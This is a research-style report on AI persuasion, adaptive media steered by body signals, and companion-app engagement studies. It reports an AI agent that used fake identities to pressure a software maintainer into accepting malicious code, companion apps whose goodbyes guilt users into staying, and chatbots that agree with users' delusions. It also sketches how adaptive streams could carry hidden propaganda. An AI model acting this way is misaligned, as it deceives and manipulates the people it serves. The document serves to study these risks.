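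The researchers would have to measure the outcome outside the chat, for example from hospital records, because a user whose chatbot stops agreeing with him may stop telling it about his delusion. The study would also have to be very large. If 3 in 10,000 users of the current version went to hospital with psychosis in a year, and the other version cut that by a quarter, researchers would need about 730,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

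That is too many people for a university to study, but fewer than one in 500 of ChatGPT's weekly users. A finding of no difference would rule out only the chatbot's agreement as a cause, since constant availability or emotional attachment might still do harm. Some users would also switch to a rival chatbot that agreed with them, which would make the effect look smaller.

OpenAI has already made a change of this sort without a published trial of its effects on users. It estimates that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, but it didn't report whether fewer users ended up in crisis.

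### When the pressure is deliberate

An AI system can also pressure someone to achieve a goal. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program, to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused.

In the persuasion experiments, each participant had one persuader, but a single system can use fake identities to pose as several people. A maintainer who gets the same request from several apparent strangers may think that a whole community wants the change.

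The maintainer could inspect the code, and so could judge the change without working out who was real. Someone with the delusion that the government is watching him has no such test, and may take a lack of evidence as proof that the watchers are well hidden.

One refusal is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the next maintainer would respond. An approach that worked 90% of the time would still fail in one attempt out of ten. Approving changes is also an ordinary part of a maintainer's job. If an agent disguised harmful code well enough, the maintainer would think the approval was routine, so the agent wouldn't have to persuade anyone to do something drastic.

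## How would media that adapts to body signals work, and which parts exist?

All the parts of a closed loop exist, from the sensor to the video generator, some as products and some only in laboratories. Researchers have joined them into small working loops, but nobody seems to have publicly combined a body sensor with story video that a model generates in real time.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a woman watches a thriller at home, and her watch sends her pulse to the company that streams it. Each turn of the loop lasts ten seconds:

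1. The watch measures her pulse, which has risen from 70 to 76 beats a minute.
2. Software estimates from this that she is fairly tense.
3. The system chooses or generates the next ten seconds, say a chase or an argument.
4. It scores that scene by how much her pulse changes.
5. It updates its record of what works on her, and the loop starts again.

In the third step, the system picks the scene with the highest expected reaction, given everything it has recorded about her. In symbols, it looks for the scene *x* that maximises

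E[*r* | *x*, *h*],

where *r* is her reaction, *h* is her history and E means the average to expect. If chases have raised her pulse by 10 beats six times out of ten and otherwise done nothing, the expected rise is 6 beats. If arguments have raised it by 4 beats nine times out of ten, the expected rise is 3.6, so the system shows a chase. After three chases in a row, another might work only twice in ten times. Its expected rise is then 2, and the argument wins.

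A system that always picked the current favourite would never test whether she likes something else more, so it has to try uncertain options now and then.

The company decides which reaction to reward, and the film depends heavily on that decision. These numbers are made up:

| Next scene | Rise in pulse (beats per minute) | Her rating of the film the next day (out of 10) | Chance she starts another episode |
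|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Reconciliation | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Cliffhanger | 6 | 5 | 70% |

The scene a viewer sees depends on which response the company rewards the system for producing. The system will show the chase if the reward is for a faster pulse, the reconciliation if it is for satisfaction, and the cliffhanger if it is for further viewing. With the same equipment, a meditation app could reward a falling pulse. A political campaign could reward a warmer reaction to its candidate, and it would be the only one of these trying to persuade the viewer.

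### A film that cuts when attention drops

*The MOMENT*, a 24-minute science-fiction thriller from 2018, ran a loop like this on very simple equipment. One viewer wore a NeuroSky headset, a consumer device with a single dry sensor for EEG (the electrical activity of the brain, measured at the scalp). The director, Richard Ramchurn, prepared three parallel storylines across 17 scenes, and each scene used two of them. The film cut to the other storyline when the headset's attention reading fell, and otherwise stayed on the current one.

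At the end of each scene, six rules determined the next pair of storylines, based on how long the viewer had attended to each one and how often the film had cut. For example, if attention was split about evenly, the rules brought in the third storyline to avoid a stalemate. They didn't simply maximise attention, because Ramchurn wanted variety and continuity, and the people without a headset also had to be able to enjoy the film.

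Ramchurn, Martindale and colleagues (2019), in *From Director's Cut to User's Cut*, studied 56 screenings for 279 people in a converted caravan in Sheffield. The 29 cleanly logged screenings all took different paths through the film. Headset wearers rated the film 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for the rest of the audience. Most headset wearers tried to control the film but felt they had only partial control, and one doubted having any.

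It's hard to tell from this how well the headset measured attention, because a film that cut at random would also have been different every time. The headset wearers had volunteered for a role that others wanted, which could explain their higher ratings. Screenings with a fake headset would have settled this, but Ramchurn and colleagues don't report any. The University of Nottingham's *The MOMENT (2018)* puts the number of possible versions at more than 18 billion, but all of them use pre-recorded footage.

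### What the sensors can tell

A gaze tracker shows where someone is looking, but people stare both at things they love and at things that disgust them. Excitement raises the pulse, but so do coffee and walking. At 70 beats a minute, a ten-second scene contains only about 12 beats, which is little data for judging a viewer's reaction.

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, which they do when aroused. The response takes a second or more to begin, so reactions to quick cuts overlap. Cameras can track facial movements, but people may barely move their faces when watching alone and may smile out of politeness when watching with friends.

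EEG responds within a fraction of a second, but it's very noisy. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict people's EEG responses to images. The best model's predictions correlated with the real recordings at 0.34. Given the noise in those recordings, a conservative estimate of the highest possible correlation was about 0.39, so a much better model would have gained little. These figures are averages over almost half a second, and the correlation was about 0.6 roughly a tenth of a second after an image appeared. When the team ran its own experiment with 10 people, it left four of them out of some analyses because their recordings were too poor.

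Even a clean recording can be ambiguous, because different images can produce similar EEG responses. "Attention" and "arousal" are estimates, and a system that adjusts media to raise them will also respond to their errors. For instance, chewing creates electrical activity that an EEG sensor picks up. If the software mistakes this activity for excitement, the system will learn to show whatever people watch while eating.

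Laboratories reduce noise by repeating a stimulus and averaging the responses. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* uses recordings from monkeys that saw each image 31 to 51 times. Averaging 40 readings cuts random noise by a factor of about 6, but adaptive media can't rely on this method because viewers won't watch the same scene 40 times.

### How long it takes to learn what works

Suppose the streaming company wants to know whether fast or slow cutting excites one particular viewer more. Her reactions vary a lot from clip to clip, and the gap between the two averages is only 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs this many clips of each kind:

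*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

To detect a gap of 0.2, the company needs about 390 clips of each kind, which take over two hours to show at ten seconds each. For a gap of 0.5, it needs about 63 of each, or 21 minutes. Halving the gap quadruples the time. The test answers only one question about editing, and the viewer's taste may well have changed after 390 fast-cut clips.

The company can act on less certainty than a scientist would need, though. With a gap of 0.2, the better style would be ahead about 84% of the time after 50 clips of each, or 17 minutes. A system could use the leading style and keep checking. It would be wrong about one time in six, which is too often for a clinical trial but tolerable in entertainment.

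Pooling data across viewers is much faster. If about 780 people each watched one clip, the comparison would take ten seconds. A service with a million simultaneous viewers could run more than 1,200 such comparisons at once.

The company learns about the average viewer this way. If half the audience prefers fast cuts and the other half prefers slow ones just as strongly, the average difference is zero even though everyone has a preference. A good system would start with what worked on similar people and adjust as it took readings from the individual.

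### Predicting a reaction before anyone watches

The company could test far fewer scenes if a model predicted the reactions first. Meta has built models that use video, sound and text to predict fMRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first of these models won a 2025 competition in predicting brain responses.

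Its successor, TRIBE v2, draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) compared its predictions with the average response of groups it had not trained on. On the cleanest dataset the correlation was near 0.4, about twice the correlation between the median individual's scan and the group average. The model's prediction is therefore a better guide to how a typical brain responds to a film than a scan of one person.

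TRIBE v2 also shows how much pooling data from many people helps. After being tuned on at most an hour of scans from a new person, the model was two to four times as accurate as a simpler model trained only on that person's data. In a separate test, accuracy rose with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off.

Predicting brain activity is useful to a media company only if brain activity helps predict what viewers will do. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) tested this on the first minute of 48 videos. It compared the overall strength of TRIBE's predicted brain response with the moments viewers replayed most. After correction for position in the video, the correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). Soundtrack loudness had a similar correlation with replays, at 0.04.

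A more elaborate analysis of the brain data reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a method that used no brain data. Both methods had learned only that viewers tend to replay the same parts of any video, such as the opening.

The study doesn't rule out a very weak link. Its version of TRIBE also covers only the surface of the brain, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens, a deeper reward area whose activity predicted popularity in earlier research. But the result is a good reason to doubt anyone who sells predicted brain scans as a measure of engagement.

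Speed is another obstacle. The model took 6 to 13 minutes of GPU time per clip (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models), so comparing 100 candidate clips would take 10 to 22 GPU hours. A studio could wait that long while editing a film, but a system choosing the next scene while someone watches would have to spread the work over a great many chips. TRIBE v2's licence also allows free use only for academic and nonprofit research, and companies need a separate arrangement, according to TUN.

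### Images made for a chosen part of the brain

Researchers can also choose a brain response first and then search for an image that produces it. Teams led by Pouya Bashivan and Carlos Ponce did this in 2019, using recordings from inside the brain. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes one method. Researchers train a network to predict how an animal's brain cells respond to ordinary pictures, then use the network to synthesise pictures that should excite chosen cells as much as possible. When they showed such pictures to the animal, the cells responded as predicted.

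A second method uses the cells' responses to guide the search directly. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, monkeys with implanted electrodes saw each image for a tenth of a second, followed by a slightly longer blank. The firing rate of a chosen cell or small group of cells was the image's score, and an optimiser used the scores to propose the next batch. This is a complete closed loop that tests up to four images a second, but it requires electrodes in the brain.

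Human experiments have to be less direct. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used NeuroGen, which combines an image generator with a model of human vision. NeuroGen made 100 images in each of 1,000 categories, predicted the brain's response to all 100,000, and refined images from the best categories. People's brain responses changed when they saw the optimised images. Greta Tuckute and colleagues have done similar work with sentences that drive or suppress activity in the brain's language areas.

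*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two-second videos. The system treats a prompt as a list of genes, such as subject, lighting and camera movement. It generates 20 candidates, keeps the top 30% by predicted brain response, then mixes and mutates their genes to produce the next batch. For each target brain area, it tests 400 images and then 200 videos. It converged on faces when the target was an area that responds to faces, and on people interacting when the target was an area linked to social life.

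Nobody has yet shown these videos to people in a scanner. They may partly exploit the model's mistakes, so Tang and colleagues call for tests on real brains. Even if the videos work, strong activity in a face area doesn't make someone afraid or loyal, or unable to stop watching. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closer to emotion. It describes images synthesised to activate models of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other feelings.

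### Can a generator keep up?

*The MOMENT* could cut at once because its footage already existed. A generator would have to make each ten-second scene in under ten seconds.

The *‘video generation’ directory*, a reading list by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes a 2024 system that animates talking faces in real time and TurboDiffusion, a 2025 method claimed to make one common kind of video generator 100 to 200 times faster. With that speedup, a scene that took ten minutes to generate would take 3 to 6 seconds. That would be fast enough, provided the picture was still good and the story still made sense after an hour.

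The list also includes a world model from Waymo, the self-driving car company. World models generate a simulated environment and can update it as someone acts in it. In principle, a developer could use a pulse reading as the input instead of steering.

A system can also hide its delays by preparing several possible next scenes while the current one plays. With three options for each ten-second step, it would generate 30 seconds of video every ten seconds and throw away two thirds of it, which would triple the company's cost of generating video.

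Some media already regenerates itself, but without using signals from the viewer's body. *Live Artifacts* (2026) describes a coffee advertisement that changes its slogan with the local weather and generates a new picture to match. The advertisement doesn't record how anyone reacts, so it has no feedback loop. To create one, a developer would have to add a sensor and a rule for learning from the readings.

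### An image generator steered by EEG

Li and colleagues have come closest to building the complete loop. Ten people each memorised a target image and then looked at a series of other images while the team recorded their EEG. The system used the recordings in real time to steer each new round of images towards the target. Participants also rated how similar each image was to the one they remembered, only as a check, and these ratings rose over ten rounds.

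This is a real closed loop that includes an image generator, and its images moved towards a picture that a person had in mind. But it produced only still images, and the researchers say they haven't optimised it for speed.

A second task tried to improve people's mood. Over ten rounds, the average rating of how the images made people feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The system didn't use EEG here, even though this task sounds much more like the adaptive media people worry about. Its feedback came from the ratings, which are the same sort of feedback a social media feed gets when people press "like".

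### What the body adds to clicks and watch time

Social media feeds already run a closed loop without a body sensor. They show a video, record whether the user watches it or scrolls past, and use that to choose the next one. Watch time costs almost nothing to collect, comes from every user, and is often what the company wants to increase, while a pulse is at best a clue to how long someone will watch.

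A prediction known online as "hyperslop" adds a generator to this loop. A service would generate short videos or songs and improve them through A/B tests, showing two versions to randomly chosen groups and keeping the one that holds attention better. It could adjust obvious features, such as cuteness or colour saturation, or settings inside the generator that mean nothing to a human. It might tune one version for American girls of 16 to 18 and, once generation was cheap enough, a different one for each user. People who expect this cite YouTube, where years of testing have filled the thumbnails with gaping faces.

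Hyperslop seems likely to arrive well before the biometric version, because a large service can already pool enough viewers to test small changes quickly, without persuading anyone to wear a headset.

Body signals could still add information. A skipped video gives the company one data point, while a sensor gives a reading every second and may show when the viewer lost interest. A sensor can also pick up reactions that don't lead to any action, such as the boredom of someone who finishes a dull video only because her phone is across the room.

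The gain could be fairly large if the two measures complement each other. If watch time and skin conductance each separate two versions of a scene by 0.2 standard deviations, and their errors are independent, the best combination separates them by √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. That cuts the number of clips needed from about 390 of each kind to 196. Skin conductance adds nothing if it doesn't track the outcome the company wants.

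There is some evidence that brain activity contains information about people's preferences that they don't report. Sahu and Pandey summarise studies in which brain scans helped predict which songs became popular, which crowdfunding projects succeeded and which newspaper articles people shared. In some of these studies, the scans improved on predictions based only on what people said they liked. A company with watch time from millions of users already has much better information than stated preferences, so these studies don't show that a headset would improve its feed.

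Body signals are probably more useful where there are few clicks to learn from, such as during a film or a sales pitch in virtual reality. A seller might want to know which sentence raised the listener's pulse, if the law allows him to measure it.

### What nobody has joined yet

| Part of the loop | Furthest stage so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the body | Products, such as watches and EEG headsets | Clean signals from people who move, talk and eat |
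| Estimating a state | Products that report an attention score | Proof that the score matches what the viewer feels |
| Choosing from existing clips | Products using clicks; a prototype using EEG (*The MOMENT*) | Learning from one person's body over many films |
| Generating the next scene | Products for video; some systems work in real time | Long, coherent stories at full speed |
| Predicting reactions | Research models, such as TRIBE v2 | A link from predicted brain activity to behaviour |
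| The whole loop | A prototype with still images (*MindPilot*) | Video, speed, and body signals that steer emotion |

Some large companies own several of these parts. Meta, for example, sells headsets, runs some of the world's biggest feeds and built TRIBE v2, which it presents as a neuroscience tool. Joining the parts would take a lot of engineering, but Meta could first run a simple experiment, without a video generator, to see whether it was worthwhile. It could take a group of consenting headset users and choose clips for half of them using watch time alone, and for the other half using both watch time and body signals. Any difference in how the two groups responded would be the uplift from using body signals.

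## What does adaptive media do to the people who use it?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that measured how viewers behaved after a system adapted its output to their body signals. The nearest evidence comes from social media, chatbots and companion apps. It covers how they hold people's attention, change their mood, and steer what they believe or do. These effects don't always occur together. A slot machine, for example, can hold someone's attention for hours without making them happier or changing how they vote.

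### The "digital heroin" argument

In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI could become the next wave of addictive media, which they compare to heroin. They worry about closed-loop systems that generate each clip within seconds, run by companies that earn more the longer viewers stay. They expect compulsive use on an unprecedented scale, with severe effects on mental health and young people's development. They want governments to control these systems much as they control addictive substances, particularly for minors.

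Their evidence comes from clinical observations of social media addiction and from neuroscience on dopamine, a chemical involved in how the brain learns from rewards. All of this concerns existing media. The claim about future systems depends on faster, more personal content being much more compulsive, which isn't obvious. If a feed can already find a clip that a viewer would rate 95 out of 100, a generator can add at most 5 points. A generator could improve more on the feed for someone who has unusual tastes or whose mood changes from minute to minute.

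Researchers don't agree on the word "addiction". In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher says that the science isn't settled and that some people prefer the term "problematic use", but that there is strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties. *Big tech, the state, or you?* (Stahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026), apparently the paper behind that article, calls the evidence "preliminary". Yankouskaya (2025), a co-author of that paper, had earlier cautioned that fears of addictive AI lacked sufficient support.

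### Holding attention

Some companion apps already try to stop people from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the users. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies on average were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some appealed to guilt, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

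De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 |
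| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
| The user hasn't answered its question | 55 | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, seems to refer to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people about six times as long as a friendly goodbye did, a difference of 82 seconds. Most conversations end without a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. At those rates, the most effective reply would add only 9 to 19 seconds to the average conversation.

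Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement after manipulative goodbyes, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. A system that learns only from time spent would therefore adopt a tactic that its users dislike. The company has some reason to avoid this tactic, because it also made people more likely to say they would quit the app.

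*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by researchers including several from the UK's AI Security Institute. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

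At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

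About 23% of participants individually showed that pattern, but a quarter would show it by chance if each person's wanting and liking were equally likely to rise or fall and were unrelated to each other. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When warmth was combined with conversations about personal problems, one more person in every 11 showed it.

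The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the month. Overall 44% did, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average. The evidence for growing attachment therefore comes mostly from participants' self-reports.

Two results fit badly with the comparison to heroin. The warmest version of the chatbot was less appealing and created less attachment than a moderately warm one, whereas more of an addictive drug typically makes people more dependent. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations also had little effect, although participants clearly noticed it. But the trial kept the chatbot's warmth constant for each person all month, so it didn't test a closed loop, which could look for the level that suits each person and change it when they get bored.

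People may spend a little longer with a more lifelike medium. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally expressive one. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the expressive voice group 6.16, or 42% more. The researchers had asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, and the text group's average was below that.

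Together, these experiments are strong evidence that design can prolong a conversation. There is only weak evidence that it makes ordinary users lose control over a period of months, mostly because none of these trials lasted longer than four weeks.

### Changing mood

If feeds make people miserable, leaving them should help. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested this before the 2020 US election in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about 27% of the users to stay off for six weeks, and the rest stayed off for one.

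The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, and it didn't hold up under stricter statistical tests, according to NDTV.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, found little evidence of harm in these results and noted that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms. Random assignment makes it harder for anyone's interests to bias the result but doesn't rule out bias. A small average effect could still hide serious harm to a minority. If 6 in 100 users improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average improvement would also be 0.06 standard deviations.

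The experiment may also miss part of the effect. Someone who quits alone still has friends who spend the evening on their phones, and she can switch to another app. All participants were adults, but a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media harms adolescents on a scale large enough to affect whole populations. It notes that the brain is unusually plastic during puberty, so watching very short videos for hours every day is especially likely to alter it.

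Experts broadly agree that heavy use is associated with problems. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes a panel of more than 120 specialists who linked it to poor sleep, attention difficulties and behavioural addiction. But the panel found the evidence on age limits and school bans limited and inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the harm would disappear if teenagers used their phones less.

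The MIT and OpenAI trial has a similar problem. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end, but nobody had assigned them to use it more, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT caused the drop or something else did, such as the season.

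After adjusting for time spent, people in the two voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely than those in the text group, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale. This goes against the idea that a more lifelike medium must be more addictive. The result is somewhat uncertain, though, because voice itself led people to talk for longer, which complicates the adjustment for time. The advantage also shrank among heavier users.

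Kirk and colleagues' trial provides stronger evidence about cause, at least for warmth. People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction.

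People assigned to talk to the chatbot about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss British politics with it. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, about as large as the benefit from leaving Facebook. Comparison with people in a separate trial, who talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that the political conversations helped rather than that the emotional ones did harm, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

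There is fairly good evidence that media can change someone's mood for a few minutes, as the image generator described earlier did using viewers' ratings. The trials suggest that lasting effects on adults are small on average. There is no comparable evidence for adolescents or for people who spend hours a day with an AI companion.

### Steering belief or action

The warm chatbots did change one kind of belief. After a month, their users agreed about 5 points more with statements that AI is actually conscious or can feel pain. A single conversation had no such effect, so repeated contact seems to matter.

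But the warm versions simulated emotions and claimed to have lived through things, which is the sort of testimony that would lead someone to think AI is conscious. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that warmth makes people believe whatever a chatbot tells them. Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether a month of friendly conversation makes people easier to persuade about taxes or war. A researcher could test this by having the warm and cold versions both argue for the same policy on the last day.

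Video doesn't seem to be much more persuasive than text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies of political messages in which video had only a small advantage, and another study in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not increase the effect of a video conversation. This fits their finding that persuasion depends heavily on how many facts a model can convey. A typical 294-word reply from their AI would take about two minutes to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and most people could read it faster.

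Those studies used finished messages or human conversation partners. Media that used body signals to detect when a viewer was losing interest, and then changed its argument, might be better at steering beliefs or actions. That is a guess for now, because there is no direct evidence either way. Neither the experimental film that cut between storylines nor the EEG-guided image generator was meant to persuade anyone.

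### When would it be more than a public-health problem?

Adaptive media could meet an official threshold for severe harm through scale alone. Suppose a service takes one productive hour a week from each of 500 million people, and each hour is worth $10. The loss would be $260 billion a year, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm if wasted time counts as economic damage. By the same calculation, television would have met the definition long ago. Most people would call this a public-health or economic problem rather than a catastrophe, because each person loses little and can stop using the service.

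The harm from adaptive media would be different if people couldn't stop using it, or if the damage remained after they stopped. In the Facebook experiment, adults felt slightly better within weeks of leaving, which is mildly reassuring. Harm to a child's development may be permanent, but a four-week trial couldn't establish that. A society could also become too dependent on the product to restrict it, as in Martin's scenario of compulsive virtual companions.

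The most plausible route to catastrophe is for someone to use adaptive media to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and that it is hard to hold people's attention for that long without paying them. Media that people can't put down would solve this. For someone who watches two hours a day, a weekly 14-minute conversation with a favourite character about the coming election would take up less than 2% of her viewing time.

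The character wouldn't need to be more persuasive than current models, because much of its influence could come from reaching many people repeatedly. Viewers might resent the propaganda and leave, which would cost the owner money, but he might accept the loss if he wanted power more than profit. Knowing that an AI was behind the propaganda probably wouldn't protect viewers much, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive.

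### Haven't people said this about every new medium?

People have worried about novels, comic books, television and video games, and society survived all of them. Fang and colleagues cite research in which deeply involved online players did better, socially and psychologically, than lonely people who played more casually, so hours of play alone would have been a misleading measure of the danger. The small effect of leaving Facebook also suggests that the more dramatic claims about feeds were exaggerated, at least for adults.

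This record is a good reason to demand evidence before calling anything digital heroin. It is a weaker guide to a medium that can measure each viewer and adapt to her, because a comic book is the same for every reader. Some worries about feeds have also held up in court. Meta and YouTube lost a landmark addiction trial, though a decision about particular plaintiffs doesn't show how common the harm is. *Brainrot* (2026), which calls addiction an overlooked AI risk, observes that most policy proposals against social media addiction don't cover AI services, which hardly looks like a panic.

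### What would show that a threshold had been crossed?

High viewing time alone wouldn't show that adaptive media harms people, because someone who watches for six hours and is glad she did looks the same in the company's data as someone who tried to stop after one hour but watched for six.

A better test would put viewers in pairs. One viewer's reactions would steer the stream, and the other would watch the same stream, so a consistent difference between those who steered and those who only watched would come from the adaptation. With about 4,400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from leaving Facebook. Large platforms could easily recruit that many consenting adults.

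Each viewer would set a daily limit before starting and could earn money by keeping to it. Loss of control would mean that many more people in the adaptive group broke their limits, gave up the money, and missed work or sleep as a result. A developer might, for example, set the capability threshold at one extra case per 50 ordinary users and the alert threshold at one per 200. At one in 50, a service with a billion users would have 20 million extra cases.

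To test for lasting harm, researchers would have to follow people for months after they stopped using adaptive media, ideally using school, work or medical records as well as questionnaires. Because it would be unethical to give children a stream designed to be compulsive, researchers could instead study what happens when a platform removes features from some children's accounts and not others.

To test persuasion, the researchers would randomly vary the message hidden in the stream, such as support for or opposition to a local tax, and later offer viewers a choice that requires them to give something up. If the adaptive stream persuaded many more people than the same stream without adaptation, and the difference lasted until they voted, adaptive media would belong under a manipulation threshold even if viewers had enjoyed it.

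## How much further could persuasion go, and what would hold it back?

The best models are already more persuasive than expert humans in text, at least on policy questions and small donations. Nobody has shown that an AI can reliably get ordinary people to do things they would strongly resist. People disagree about how much more persuasive models could become. This matters for defences because a warning that works against a good salesman may fail against a much more persuasive model.

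### Five levels of persuasion

The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* sets out a ladder, with two versions of the fourth step.

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause they didn't have before |
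| 4a. Hypnotic, at scale | Do this to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they can't make sense of |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make someone do anything their body is capable of |

The author would be surprised if anything above 4a turned out to be possible.

The main reason to think AI persuasion might stay **subhuman** is that people know they are talking to a machine. Similarly, an early film of a train supposedly made audiences duck, but better films never sent them running for the exits, because they knew they were in a cinema. But this objection has failed for opinions on policy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), people in Britain talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Even without a label, at least 98% knew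 it was an AI, and it still moved them by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.

An ordinary person spends perhaps 1% of their time learning to persuade, while a model trains on material of every kind. But people often persuade by offering something in return, as when a salesman offers a test drive or an employer offers a salary. The canvassers and debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues tested were strangers with nothing to offer, so the AI's win over them doesn't show that it could out-persuade a boss or a spouse.

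Some humans have reached the level of a **charismatic leader**, so it is possible in principle. An AI might reach it by being useful. If it ran a company or a ministry much better than people could, many would follow its advice even without great speeches. But famous persuaders may owe much of their influence to their circumstances. Rasputin had a hold over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and other people who saw his influence murdered him. Dictators also had posters on every corner, which a model wouldn't get through eloquence alone.

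**Hypnotic, at scale.** If a model could do this to one person, running many copies of it would be comparatively easy. The author doubts that tailoring the message to each individual would add much beyond sorting people into about 100 types, and the evidence so far supports that doubt. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that a neutral, untailored assistant was at least as persuasive as any tailored version, which is consistent with earlier trials of personalisation. Persuasion can still reach large numbers of people without tailoring, as religious texts have done by moving millions with the same words.

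Truly hypnotic persuasion might be possible, since people do sometimes act out of character and an AI that analysed enough cases might discover why. Human hypnosis gives reason to doubt it. Hypnosis needs a willing and suggestible subject, it can't make people do just anything, and some of it may be people playing along.

**Arbitrary control.** Every action a person can perform must have some brain state that would produce it. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by making certain brain cells sensitive to light and shining light on them, but that takes surgery, and a seizure is much cruder than walking across a room to pick something up. Someone who knows an AI model's weights can find harmless-looking inputs that force a particular output, but nobody has the equivalent of those weights for a human brain. Even with them, the brain might be too chaotic to steer for more than a moment,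 or might require too much computation to simulate. Researchers have designed images that excite chosen brain areas, but these are far from giving arbitrary control over a person's actions.

### Is there a ceiling?

The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the same post, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives about 10^43 strings of ten words, but it's possible that none would work, and an AI couldn't try many of them on one man before he stopped listening.

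Caplan is probably right about ten words, but an assistant gets many more than that. Someone who reads its replies for half an hour a day, at 250 words a minute, reads about 2.7 million words a year. Over that time the assistant can build a record of being right, which no single message can do. No one yet knows whether months of trust make people easier to persuade on a question that matters to them.

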